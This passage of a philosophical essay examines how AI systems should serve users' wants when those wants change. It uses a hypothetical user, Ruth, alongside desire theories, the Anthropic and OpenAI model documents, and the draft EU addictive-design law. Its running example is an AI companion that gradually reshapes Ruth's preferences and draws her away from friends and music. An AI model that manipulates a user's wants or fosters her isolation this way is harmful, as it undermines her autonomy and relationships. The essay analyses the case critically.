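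Most people would refuse, and would always regret the addiction if Parfit went ahead. But the regret might be fairly mild. They might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and find it a nuisance to carry the drug around. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satisfying each day's craving adds 10 and each day's regret subtracts 2. The drug then adds 8 a day, or 2,920 a year. Any theory that adds up satisfied desires, which Parfit calls summative, implies that he has done these people a great favour.

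Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict and, once you were one, you would prefer to be cured. Parfit doesn't count the cravings because you had already considered them when you formed this preference.

Parfit has a second case against adding up. He imagines that he could have either fifty superb years or an indefinite number of years that are barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If the second life is long enough, it has the larger total. Parfit doesn't believe it would be the better life, and thinks he would probably prefer the first whichever he got. A service that supplies small satisfactions without limit also looks good when they are added up, but a user who considers her evenings as a whole may reject it, as Parfit rejects the longer life.

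Many people have no settled preference about their lives as a whole, or form one only when somebody asks. A grand ambition can also make a person miserable, as it did Carroll and colleagues' unhappy poet. But the main difficulty concerns people whose global preferences change. The drug case is easy because the addict agrees with the person he would otherwise have been. In such cases, Parfit writes, someone would globally prefer the other life "whichever way his actual life went". Ruth doesn't meet this condition in the changed-wants version. Before the change she would choose a life with music and her brother, and afterwards she would choose the companion. Both preferences are global, so we can't use their scope to choose between them.

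### What a better-informed person would want

People often want the wrong thing because they don't know enough. Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would want now if they foresaw all the consequences of every course open to them and imagined them adequately. Parfit points out that Sidgwick went on to reject this definition, though people who quote it seldom notice. Sidgwick thought even a fully informed person might want something irrational.

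In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person confronts the relevant facts repeatedly, vividly and at suitable moments. If Ruth pictured her empty chair at the quartet each time she reached for the video app, her desire to watch might fade.

But vivid facts can also destroy harmless wants. Allan Gibbard observed that someone who dwelt on what goes on inside other people's digestive systems might no longer want to eat in company. And a want acquired early in childhood may persist however many facts the person learns. Brandt's test shows how a person's psychology responds to information, which may not be how she has reason to respond.

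Peter Railton distinguished the fully informed person from the person whose good is being judged. In *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie is ill in a foreign country and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. He would want himself to want clear fluids. The distinction matters because someone who knows everything has different needs, so Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to see a doctor even though he has no use for one himself.

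The adviser is convincing about milk because he needs only some medical facts and a wish to get better, which Lonnie shares. Choosing between whole ways of life is much harder. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that an adviser has to know what each life is like for the person living it, and that some lives can't be sampled by somebody who knows all the others. One example is the life of an Amish person who knows little about the alternatives. An adviser who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience that one as the Amish person does.

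Perhaps she could live the lives one at a time, forget each before starting the next, and recall them all at the end. Sobel doubts that this would produce a single reliable verdict, since we don't know what such a strange process would do to her judgment. She might also come to see ordinary human life the way we would see our own lives after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person she is advising would be better off dead.

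Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that how a fact affects someone depends on their character. To appreciate some lives, an adviser would need traits that the person she advises lacks. By the time she could appreciate all of them, she would have changed so much that it is unclear why that person should listen to her.

Suppose we want an adviser to compare Ruth's musical life with her life with the companion. An adviser with the old Ruth's affections and ear for music will find the new evenings empty, while one with the tastes that three years with the companion gave Ruth will find rehearsals boring. An adviser with both sets of tastes will have the same disagreement within herself that we wanted her to resolve.

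Information is still useful. An assistant can tell someone that the milk will make her ill, or that a colleague she suspects of spying was on holiday at the time, without modelling an ideal version of her. The objections are to the much larger claim that enough information would settle which life is best for her.

### Consent beforehand

An actual agreement is easier to find than an ideal adviser's opinion. It also matters morally, because a person who agrees to something takes some responsibility for it. But an agreement covers only what the person understood she was accepting. Ruth read that her companion would adapt to her and that her tastes might shift. She accepted a risk, as a patient does before an operation. The patient's consent makes the operation permissible, but the result can still be bad.

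Some results are also impossible to understand in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a child, where the experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and may change what they care about. Paul compares these choices to an offer to become a vampire, which all your vampire friends recommend. They know what it is like, but they judge it by what they care about as vampires. Ruth would have had the same problem even if she had interviewed a hundred satisfied users of the companion.

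Ruth thought for a month before entering the simulated quartet, which makes her consent there much better than her consent to the companion. She knew both the process and the result, including the forgetting. If consent could ever show that an outcome was good for someone, it should do so here. But people make careful, well-informed decisions that turn out badly, and someone who has forgotten making the decision will never be able to find out.

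### Approval afterwards

Parfit uses a choice between two evenings to show that a person's approval in hindsight proves little, even though she then knows how things turned out. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. Knowing what both would be like, he stays at home and never regrets it. It may also be true that if he had gone to the party, he would never have regretted that. If a lack of regret showed that the chosen evening was better, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible.

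So we also have to ask what the person would have thought if she had chosen differently. Suppose Parfit would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in and read. He concludes that reading gives him the better evening. This seems sensible when the options differ only in how he spends one night.

The same comparison favours Ruth's companion. In the invented scores used earlier, she rates her life at 6 if the companion leaves her wants alone and 10 if it shifts them. She would be glad either way, but more so after the shift. Parfit's evening at home did not change how he judges evenings, but the companion produced the standard by which Ruth rates her life at 10. A rule that ranks outcomes by strength of approval would favour whichever service was best at producing approval.

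### Counting every want, including the bad ones

Theorists usually turn to informed wants or whole-life wants because some ordinary wants seem too defective to count. Heathwood rejects this reason in *The Problem of Defective Desires* and defends a desire theory based on the wants people actually have. His opponents' examples include ill-informed, irrational, base, poorly cultivated, pointless and artificially aroused desires, as well as the desire to be badly off. He argues that each kind either isn't defective or is defective in a way that the theory can accommodate.

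Ill-informed wants show how an outcome can be bad by the person's own standards. Suppose Ruth is thirsty and wants a glass of water, not knowing that it is contaminated. On an actual-desire theory, drinking it does her a little good because she gets what she wants. But it then makes her ill for a week, which frustrates dozens of her other wants. We can therefore say that the drink was bad for her on the whole without discounting her thirst or consulting Ruth-Plus.

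Regretted use works in the same way. Each video satisfies a small want, but the evenings she spends watching keep her out of the quartet. If the wants she frustrates outweigh those she satisfies, the evenings are bad for her. The theory also covers shrunken aims. Every want Ruth still has may be satisfied, but if she had found a duet partner and kept up with her brother, she might have wanted much more and got most of it. Her life would then have contained more satisfaction, so she is worse off than she could have been, although she doesn't think so.

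This reply depends on comparing totals, which is what made Parfit's drug look beneficial. A desire theorist can avoid that result by counting only wants for things that attract the person, not wants that merely drive her to act. This would exclude the addict's craving if he finds nothing appealing in the injection, and probably also the drive without pleasure that Berridge found in rats. But Ruth's companion does attract her, so on the total view her changed life is better for her if it contains more satisfaction of this kind. A desire theorist may accept that, but anyone who wants to object to the change will need a different argument.

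### Whether true preferences exist

Economists have had a parallel argument about people whose choices are inconsistent. Behavioural economists often try to work out what such people would choose if they made no mistakes, and treat this as what they really want. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no support for believing in this agent.

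Their argument uses a cafeteria in which people tend to take whatever is at the front, cake on some days and fruit on others. Even a customer with unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning power and self-control might feel more like cake when he sees it first, and this feeling involves no error of fact or logic. Correcting people's mistakes would therefore leave their choices inconsistent, so there may be no purified preference for an adviser to discover.

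People's choices are inconsistent. Julia Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. A designer who wants to serve users' true preferences therefore has to show that they exist, and can't assume that they explain whatever is left after removing some known biases. The finding doesn't prove Infante and his co-authors right, though, because a person with stable preferences can still choose carelessly.

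Cass Sunstein, who with Richard Thaler made "nudges" popular, replied to Sugden's criticisms in an article of 2018. Nudges are small changes, such as moving the fruit, that steer people without forbidding anything. He and Thaler had proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein distinguishes three situations:

1. People already know what they want, and the nudge helps them get it, as a satellite navigation system does for a driver.
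2. People have a self-control problem, and the nudge helps them to overcome it.
3. People would be content with the results of several different nudges, or the nudge itself helps to form the preference by which they judge it.

In the third situation, Sunstein accepts that his criterion doesn't select a single answer.

This is a good reply for regretted use. Ruth has asked for the videos to stop after half an hour, so we can justify that limit without finding a rational agent hidden inside her. We need the inner agent only when we want to overrule everything she says. Her companion, however, belongs in Sunstein's third category. She would be content with her old life if the companion left her wants alone and with her new one if it changed them, so the instruction to make her better off by her own judgment permits either.

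Knowing the reasons behind a want might help. Li describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues that AI systems should work from values that have some justification, since bare preferences can come from manipulation or addiction. Suppose Ruth had told her companion that she played the viola for the company of three friends and the satisfaction of getting something difficult right. The companion could then infer that quiet evenings with it give her neither, even though she enjoys them. This would be better than counting ratings, but it would work only while she kept her reasons, and three years of comfortable evenings could change those as well as her wants.

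### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both of these companies have published documents on how their models should treat users, and both documents include tests based on the user's own standards. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic wants Claude to consider what a user asks for, the goals behind the request, the standards she takes for granted, her right to make her own decisions, and her long-term flourishing.

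Askell and colleagues judge a user's reliance on Claude by whether it is reliance she "would endorse on reflection." A user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and then Claude can just supply it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because he adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

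The video service clearly fails this standard in Ruth's case. Her companion is harder to judge, because on reflection she endorses relying on it. But her endorsement isn't the constitution's only test. Claude is also meant to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life, so that it can serve people's long-term well-being without imposing its own idea of the good. According to Askell and colleagues, people often see flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive; paternalism and moralising as disrespectful; and honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting growth as signs of care.

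That list is mild and widely shared, but it doesn't come from the individual user's wants. If Ruth has come to prefer isolation, Claude could go along with it under the test of reflection, but the list gives Claude a reason to encourage her to see people. The constitution leaves Claude to weigh the two, consistent with Anthropic's general preference for judgment over strict rules.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for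 themselves.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to internal tests. It warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or aims at immediate approval, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this with her. But it must not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has made.

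OpenAI gave a reason for such restraint earlier in the year in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It wrote that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The rule about predictions avoids much of the trouble with ideal advisers. The model doesn't have to work out what a fully informed Ruth would want, because it can inform the real Ruth and see what she does. The rule also limits the damage from a wrong guess, since Ruth can ignore the suggestion. But the outcome then depends entirely on how she responds. Ruth still cares about her friendship with the recipient when the model warns her about an angry email, but when it gives a similar warning about the companion, three years on, she no longer minds.

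If a person's aims had shrunk, the model would have to notice this before it could raise it. The revised Spec includes guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want, so an assistant that had talked with Ruth for years could mention a new quartet in her town. But it could also treat her recent requests as the best evidence of her tastes and send another recipe instead. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

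Agency isn't a purely internal standard either. Some people would still prefer to have a machine decide for them after thinking it over carefully. Helping them to choose for themselves may well be right, but the reason can't be that they want it. The Spec partly addresses this by making much of its guidance a default that users can change. Both documents describe aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge something similar about Claude.

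### Five tests on four versions of Ruth's life

The table applies each test to the cases as described in the first section. "Passes" means only that the test finds no objection.

| Test | Regretted use | Chosen illusion | Shrunken aims | Changed wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants about her wants | Condemned | Passes | Passes by her present wants | Condemned before the change, passes after it |
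| Wants about her whole life | Condemned | Passes when she chooses, fails by her wants inside | Condemned by her old wants, passes by her present ones | Condemned before the change, passes after it |
| Informed wants | Condemned | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on whose tastes the informed Ruth has |
| Consent beforehand | Condemned by the limit she set | Passes | Nobody asked her | She accepted the risk, but not this result |
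| Approval afterwards | Condemned | No verdict while she has forgotten | Passes | Passes |

Regretted use fails all five tests. Before Ruth opens the app, she wants to stop after half an hour, and when she goes to bed, she still wishes she had. The result is the same whichever moment we choose and however much more we tell her.

In the chosen illusion, the answer depends on whether we ask the woman when she signs the contract or later, when she believes she is playing to a real audience. More information wouldn't obviously help. She already knew the truth when she signed, and telling her later would end the life we were asking about. She might then be horrified, or she might ask the company to make her forget again.

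When a person's aims have shrunk, tests that look only at the present detect nothing wrong. Tests that look back show that Ruth once wanted music and her brother, but not whether those wants should still count. People outgrow things, and if we always favored past wants, we would have to condemn Ruth for losing interest in stamps. The informed test might do better if hearing a quartet again revived her interest. If it didn't, we would have to decide whether she had failed to appreciate the music or no longer liked it.

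Changed wants pass the test of approval afterwards because the person giving the approval now has those wants. Ruth isn't lying or confused when she says she is grateful, but her earlier self would have been dismayed, with no confusion on her part either. The change fails only the tests that use the wants Ruth had when she signed up, and we could have predicted each result by asking whether the test used her earlier wants or her later ones.

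### Choosing the judge

To condemn the changed life on Ruth's behalf, we therefore need a reason to prefer her earlier verdict. Ruth can't supply one, because the earlier and later Ruth would each choose her own standards. The conditions under which she reflects raise the same problem on a smaller scale. She might think about her life for an hour with the companion's help, or for a month at her brother's house, and reach different conclusions. Someone has to decide which occasion counts, on grounds other than the wants we are trying to judge.

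It may still be a fairly modest decision. We could adopt a rule that a person's approval doesn't count in favour of a service if the service produced it. This rule contains nothing about music, friendship or television, so people with very different ideas of a good life could accept it, just as they can agree that a company shouldn't audit its own accounts. Someone who uses it to dismiss Ruth's gratitude makes a judgment about evidence and authority without claiming to know how she should spend her evenings.

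But the rule is too broad. Under it, we would also have to dismiss the gratitude of a gambler whose therapist changed what he wanted, and any gratitude from Schlaepfer's bowling patient. We could make an exception for people who asked for the change, but some gamblers go into treatment only because their families insist, and are glad of it later. To count their gratitude and not Ruth's, we need to separate good ways of changing people from bad ones, or good results from bad ones, and none of the five tests does this.

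If every version of a person agrees that an outcome is bad, nobody else has to judge it. Parfit's addict would prefer a life without the drug whether or not he got one, and Ruth objects to her three-hour evenings before, during and after them. An AI could refuse to produce such outcomes without siding with a person's earlier or later self. This is a useful minimum, but it goes beyond the short list of prohibitions because the AI has to know a good deal about what the particular person wants.

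A person could also choose the standard in advance. When Ruth signed up, she might have told the companion to keep reminding her about her brother and the viola, whatever she said later. The choice would then be hers, at least at the time. Elsewhere in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit great estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel that the man now asking can't release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man he used to be. Ruth's companion would face a similar choice if, after three years of reminders, she told it to stop.

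## Adding rules about how wants are served and shaped

Ruth could tell her companion at the start to keep reminding her about her brother and the viola, but few people would think of doing so. A designer could protect every user by adding rules to the short list of prohibitions against practices such as preying on users' habits or reshaping their tastes without their knowledge. The longer list would still contain no view of what Ruth ought to want. People who disagree about music and television might well agree on such rules. The rules may also be easier to enforce, because an outsider can often find out what a company did to its users but not whether their lives are better for it.

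### Gert's ten rules

Some philosophers' lists already go beyond killing, injuring, coercing and lying. Bernard Gert's *How common morality relates to business and the professions* sets out ten rules that he believes all thoughtful people use, mostly without noticing. Five forbid causing harms that every rational person avoids unless she has an adequate reason not to: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. The other five forbid conduct that usually leads to those harms: deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty.

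Gert's notes make several of these rules wider than they look. Disabling someone includes causing a loss of "physical, mental or volitional abilities". Depriving someone of freedom includes acting upon them as well as taking away their opportunities, and depriving them of pleasure includes taking away sources of pleasure. The rules also cover acts that significantly raise the probability of a harm.

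In the regretted-use version of Ruth's life, she can't stop watching when she means to, but the video service hasn't taken away a volitional ability in Gert's sense. Gert and Timothy Duggan explained elsewhere that having such an ability means, roughly, being able to respond to incentives both for and against an action. Someone with severe claustrophobia may lack the ability to enter a lift, even for a large reward. Ruth would close the app at once if her kitchen caught fire, and probably for a modest sum of money.

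The rule about pleasure fits her better. The service makes her more likely to miss rehearsals, and she loses the quartet, a source of pleasure, by missing them. But a novelist whose books keep her at home on Thursdays would break the same rule. Gert can excuse the novelist because he allows people to break his rules for an adequate reason. They must first describe the act by its morally relevant features, including the harms it causes and prevents, the goods it brings, and the beliefs and desires of the person harmed. Then they must estimate what would happen if everyone knew this kind of act was allowed, and compare that with what would happen if everyone knew it was not.

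This procedure matters most for the chosen illusion. The company that sells Ruth the simulated quartet takes away her knowledge of where she is, and with it her ability to decide to leave. That seems to break the rules against disabling people and depriving them of freedom, and perhaps the rule against deceiving, which Gert says covers more than lying. But Ruth asked for it, as a patient asks for a general anaesthetic, and her desires count. Whether people would want everyone to know that companies may do this to willing customers depends on how they rank a loss of freedom against a gain in pleasure. Gert accepts that informed, impartial and rational people rank harms differently and will sometimes disagree permanently.

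The companion that changed Ruth's wants took away one source of pleasure, the viola, and gave her new ones. She has lost nothing if only her total pleasure matters. But if each source counts separately, then a friend who introduces her to good coffee also deprives her of something, because she stops enjoying instant coffee.

Ruth's assistant doesn't cause her aims to shrink. Gert has separate moral ideals, such as preventing pain and the loss of freedom, but they only encourage people to help and don't require it. In a review of Gert's book *Common Morality*, Stratton-Lake (2005) objects that someone who could help with little or no sacrifice and doesn't bother has failed to do what morality requires. The objection clearly applies to Ruth's assistant, which could mention a new quartet in her town with almost no effort. But the assistant could count this as help only if it supposed that she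 might be better off for hearing about it.

Gert's rule about doing one's duty might also apply if the assistant's makers had given it the job of looking after Ruth, but they would then have to specify what that involves. So Gert's rules cover more of what happens in Ruth's four lives than the short list does, but an AI must know how people weigh one kind of loss against another to apply them. The short list was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

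### Boundaries

A more formal proposal relies on a single rule, not to cross anyone's boundaries. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard and the firewall around a computer network. He excludes social norms, which differ from place to place. Dalrymple hoped to use this idea to make his deontic sufficiency hypothesis precise. He imagined a night-watchman AI that would score each citizen by how badly others had violated her boundaries and how far she fell short of a baseline of natural resources. The whole society's score would be the worst individual score.

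Critch's mathematical version divides the world into four parts. *V* is whatever is inside a person, and *E* is her environment. Between them lies a boundary with a passive part, *P*, through which the world affects her, and an active part, *A*, through which she affects the world. Her eyes and ears belong to *P*, and her hands and voice to *A*. Nothing gets in except through the boundary if

I(*V*′, *A*′; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*) = 0

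The primes mark the next moment, and I(X; Y | Z) measures how much information X and Y share once Z is known. If the quantity is zero, someone who knows the present state of Ruth's insides and her boundary can't better predict what happens inside her next by learning about her surroundings. Real boundaries meet this condition only approximately. A knife or a parasite gets in without passing through the senses, which raises the quantity.

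Ruth's companion and the videos reach her only through her eyes and ears, so the quantity can stay at zero while her wants change completely. Critch allows boundaries in abstract spaces, so we could draw another one around her wants. But then her brother would cross it whenever he talked her into something, and a good music teacher would cross it every week. Without some further distinction, the formal rule either permits all conversation or forbids nearly all of it, depending on which boundary we use.

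The obvious distinction is between influences Ruth welcomes and influences she doesn't. Any workable version of the rule needs this distinction, because it has to allow surgeons to cut through people's skin. The company that runs the simulated quartet may also have to cut through skin, if it uses electrodes like those in Nozick's tank. But once people can invite others across their boundaries, neither the simulation nor the companion violates Ruth's, because she welcomed both.

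This results more from the proposal's origins than from a mistake in it. Dalrymple took the idea of a night watchman from Nozick, whose minimal state protects people against force, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. Nozick could consistently hold that plugging into the experience machine is a mistake and that the state should not prevent it. Boundaries are a promising way to describe what an AI must not do to people who want to be left alone, but they give little guidance on what it may do for people who have asked for its help.

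### Exploiting compulsion

Neither boundaries nor Gert's rules clearly address the most common complaint about feeds, so a designer might add a ban on exploiting compulsion. To follow it, an AI would need evidence that someone is using a service more than she wants to, and that some feature of the service is the cause. Evidence of both is often available. Ruth has stated her limit, and surveys, breaks between videos and experiments with particular features can provide the remaining evidence.

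The difficulty lies more in the wording, because "compulsion" has several meanings. In medicine, it is a symptom that a clinician can diagnose, and most people who watch too many videos don't have it. In ordinary speech, it can mean being drawn into something one would rather not do, which makes the user's own preferences the standard. But people also call a habit compulsive because they think little of it. They tend to admire a pianist who practises for six hours a day and can't bear to miss a day, and to worry about someone who plays a video game in the same way. An AI that learned the word from ordinary usage would also learn this judgment.

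"Exploit" raises a similar problem, because it usually means gaining from someone's weakness at her expense. Many language-learning apps count how many days in a row a person has practised and go back to zero if she misses one. These streaks work through the same dislike of loss that keeps people playing a game. Some learners are grateful for them, because otherwise they wouldn't practise. If we say that the games exploit people and the language apps don't, on the grounds that learning Spanish is worthwhile, we have judged what is good for them.

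We can avoid that judgment by looking at what each person intended. A learner who wants a streak to push her may have one, but a player who wants to stop may not be pushed to continue. The rule would then be something like "do not make it harder for a person to stop than she wants it to be." This is clear enough for an AI to follow and doesn't require judging whether Spanish is worth learning. It covers regretted use but not the other three versions of Ruth's life, in which she does nothing she wants to stop doing.

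### Means a person would reject

A rule about changing wants is more relevant to Ruth's companion. We might forbid an AI to change what someone wants by means she would reject if she knew about them. This would rule out secret brain stimulation but allow the treatment that gave Schlaepfer's patient back her love of bowling, since she had agreed to the electrode.

Such a rule would add something to the short list. Suppose the companion suggests evenings in when it is raining and Ruth is tired, because it has learned that she is most likely to agree then. It tells her nothing false, but she might resent the tactic if she found out, even though she has nothing against evenings in. An AI could sometimes check by explaining what it is doing and asking whether she minds. Otherwise it would need to predict her answer and know which of its actions affect her wants. It is hard to know which actions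 do so when each suggestion has a tiny effect.

But the companion could give up every tactic that Ruth would object to and still change her. It might be patient, funny and always available. She would accept each of these qualities in a friend, and at the beginning she would object only to the changes they led to. We could extend the rule to cover changes she would reject as well as means. The rule would then come close to the objective of serving her original wants, and Carroll and colleagues showed that this objective can lock a person into ambitions that make her miserable.

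A person's own idea of acceptable means can also protect her poorly. Someone whose parents bullied her into obedience may regard bullying as a normal way to change people's minds. If an AI bullies her and she accepts it, the rule doesn't forbid it, and we may want to add that her acceptance doesn't count.

### Christman and Stoljar on autonomy

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an account of autonomy should restrict what people can want. On procedural accounts, a want is a person's own if it formed in the right way or survives the right kind of reflection, whatever the want is for. Substantive accounts also restrict what an autonomous person can want or value.

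In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman defended a procedural account of autonomy that resembles the rule about means. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a want if she paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. The account also requires that nothing interfered with her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

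Natalie Stoljar objected in *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) that people can meet conditions like these and still not be autonomous. She used a study by the sociologist Kristin Luker of Californian women who knew about contraception but had risked unwanted pregnancy. Many had weighed the pros and cons quite carefully. For example, using contraception would have meant admitting that they planned to have sex, which they thought a respectable woman didn't do. Stoljar argued that such women could pass the procedural tests, but that many feminists would deny that they had chosen autonomously, because oppressive ideas about women had shaped their reasons. She thought a theory could support this verdict only by looking at the content of what people want.

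Christman answered in 2004 that this turns autonomy into an ideal of how to live. A woman might examine a traditional, subordinate role, understand the alternatives and embrace it. Someone who calls her choice non-autonomous because of what she chose is disagreeing with her values while claiming to have found something out about her agency. Calling her choice non-autonomous also matters politically, since people often treat a lack of autonomy as a reason not to defer to somebody's choices.

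Ruth's changed wants show that the two sides of this dispute are closer than they seem. By Christman's test she is probably autonomous, if she would have let the companion's suggestions continue after seeing how they worked on her. Stoljar's view also gives little basis for an objection, because Ruth's preference for a machine's company doesn't rest on an oppressive idea about her worth. There would be a stronger basis if the companion had persuaded her that a woman of her age looks foolish on a stage. To criticise what happened to her, we would have to add that people need human company, which is a claim about welfare, not autonomy.

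Christman's account isn't completely neutral, because applying it requires deciding what interferes with reflection. Exhaustion and drunkenness clearly do. Three years with an agreeable companion that rarely contradicts Ruth might too, but only if good reflection requires hearing from people who disagree. A designer who includes that requirement in the rule is making a value judgment about how people should think. This is still a much smaller commitment than a view about violas, and people with very different lives could share it. But it means that even a rule about process that is neutral about what Ruth wants depends on a view of what condition her judgment should be in when she wants it.

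### The way back

Designers who don't trust anybody's account of good judgment might settle for letting people change their minds. A rule against making choices irreversible would apply most directly to the chosen illusion, where forgetting prevents Ruth from ever deciding to leave. In Nozick's original story, users come out of the tank every two years to choose again. The company could comply by waking Ruth for a day every two years, telling her the truth and asking whether she wants to go on.

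To follow this rule, an AI would need to know what a person could do before, whether she can still do it, and how hard it would be to go back. This is easy to find out for a subscription or a savings account. It is harder for a place in a quartet, which depends on three other people, and harder still for a person's own tastes. Ruth may still have her viola, and her old friends may want her back, but if she no longer enjoys playing, returning to rehearsals won't restore the life she had.

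Nobody can keep every option open, either. When Ruth saves for a course in instrument-making, she gives up holidays, and if she has a child, she can't undo that. An AI that refused to help with anything irreversible couldn't help her with the most important decisions of her life, so an AI that protects her options would need to know which ones matter.

Counting them won't help. Charles Taylor made this point about political freedom in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania had abolished religion, but it probably had far fewer traffic lights per person. If we only count how often the state stops people from doing something, Albania might come out as the freer country. Few people would accept that, because worship matters more than not having to wait at a junction. In the same way, the loss of Ruth's brother matters more than the loss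 of her interest in stamps. We can take that ranking from Ruth herself, but only until the companion changes it.

### The European proposal on addictive design

The simplest way back is an off switch, and a proposed EU law would require one. The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November to replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply twelve months after entering into force. The Commission had already proposed a KIDS Act to protect children online. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their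 operative provisions.

The EU's draft law would require services to let people disable features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or can reasonably foresee will encourage it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI can have this effect, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The draft also covers AI systems that simulate human relationships to keep people interacting, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026). Under a separate reform of enforcement, companies could face fines of up to 6 per cent of their annual global turnover, Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*.

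This approach defines the wrong by the user's loss of control, but lets regulators judge a feature by what its design is likely to do, without proving that it had that effect on any particular user. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". Its spokesman, Patrick Grady, points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and argues that if "compulsive" or "excessive" use makes a feature addictive, then books and television might count too.

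Grady is right that "excessive" needs a standard, but the user's own intentions can supply one. The Commission's earlier public consultation asked about features that make people spend more time and money online than they intended, according to *Digital Fairness Act*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A gripping novel can also keep someone up later than she intended, so this standard doesn't fully answer Grady, but the proposed remedy is mild enough to make the overlap tolerable. A reader loses nothing if her e-book lets her stop it from opening the next volume by itself.

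Campaigners want to define the wrong by a product's design. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a position paper from a network of digital rights groups, proposes presuming a design unfair when it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. Inspectors could check for these features without asking how they had affected users. But such a rule would also cover people who like endless scrolling and stop when they please. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes further and recommends banning design that subjects users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. A court would then have to decide what autonomy requires, which Christman and Stoljar disagree about.

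The default setting may matter as much as the definition. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, expects the result to resemble cookie banners, with confusing settings that people learn to resent. Of the consultation's respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred that people opt in. Those who answer such consultations aren't typical users, but Ruth's case supports their preference. Opting in would let her decide about the feature before she begins to watch, instead of having to find the setting while the next video is already playing.

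Other parts of the proposal come closer to a rule about process. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 5(3) would protect people in circumstances serious enough "to impair the consumer's judgment", a legal version of Christman's condition that nothing interfere with reflection. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not only from belonging to a group such as the young or the disabled. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so consumer law could apply to Ruth's third hour of videos even though she buys nothing.

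Even this careful drafting doesn't avoid judgments about what is good for people. The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of losses to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. An hour of watching counts as lost only if the person had something better to do with it. If Ruth wanted to be at rehearsal, her own preferences show that the hour was lost. If she didn't mind missing it, an economist would have to leave the hour out of the estimate or decide for her that rehearsal would have been better.

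### A verdict in Los Angeles and a law on companions

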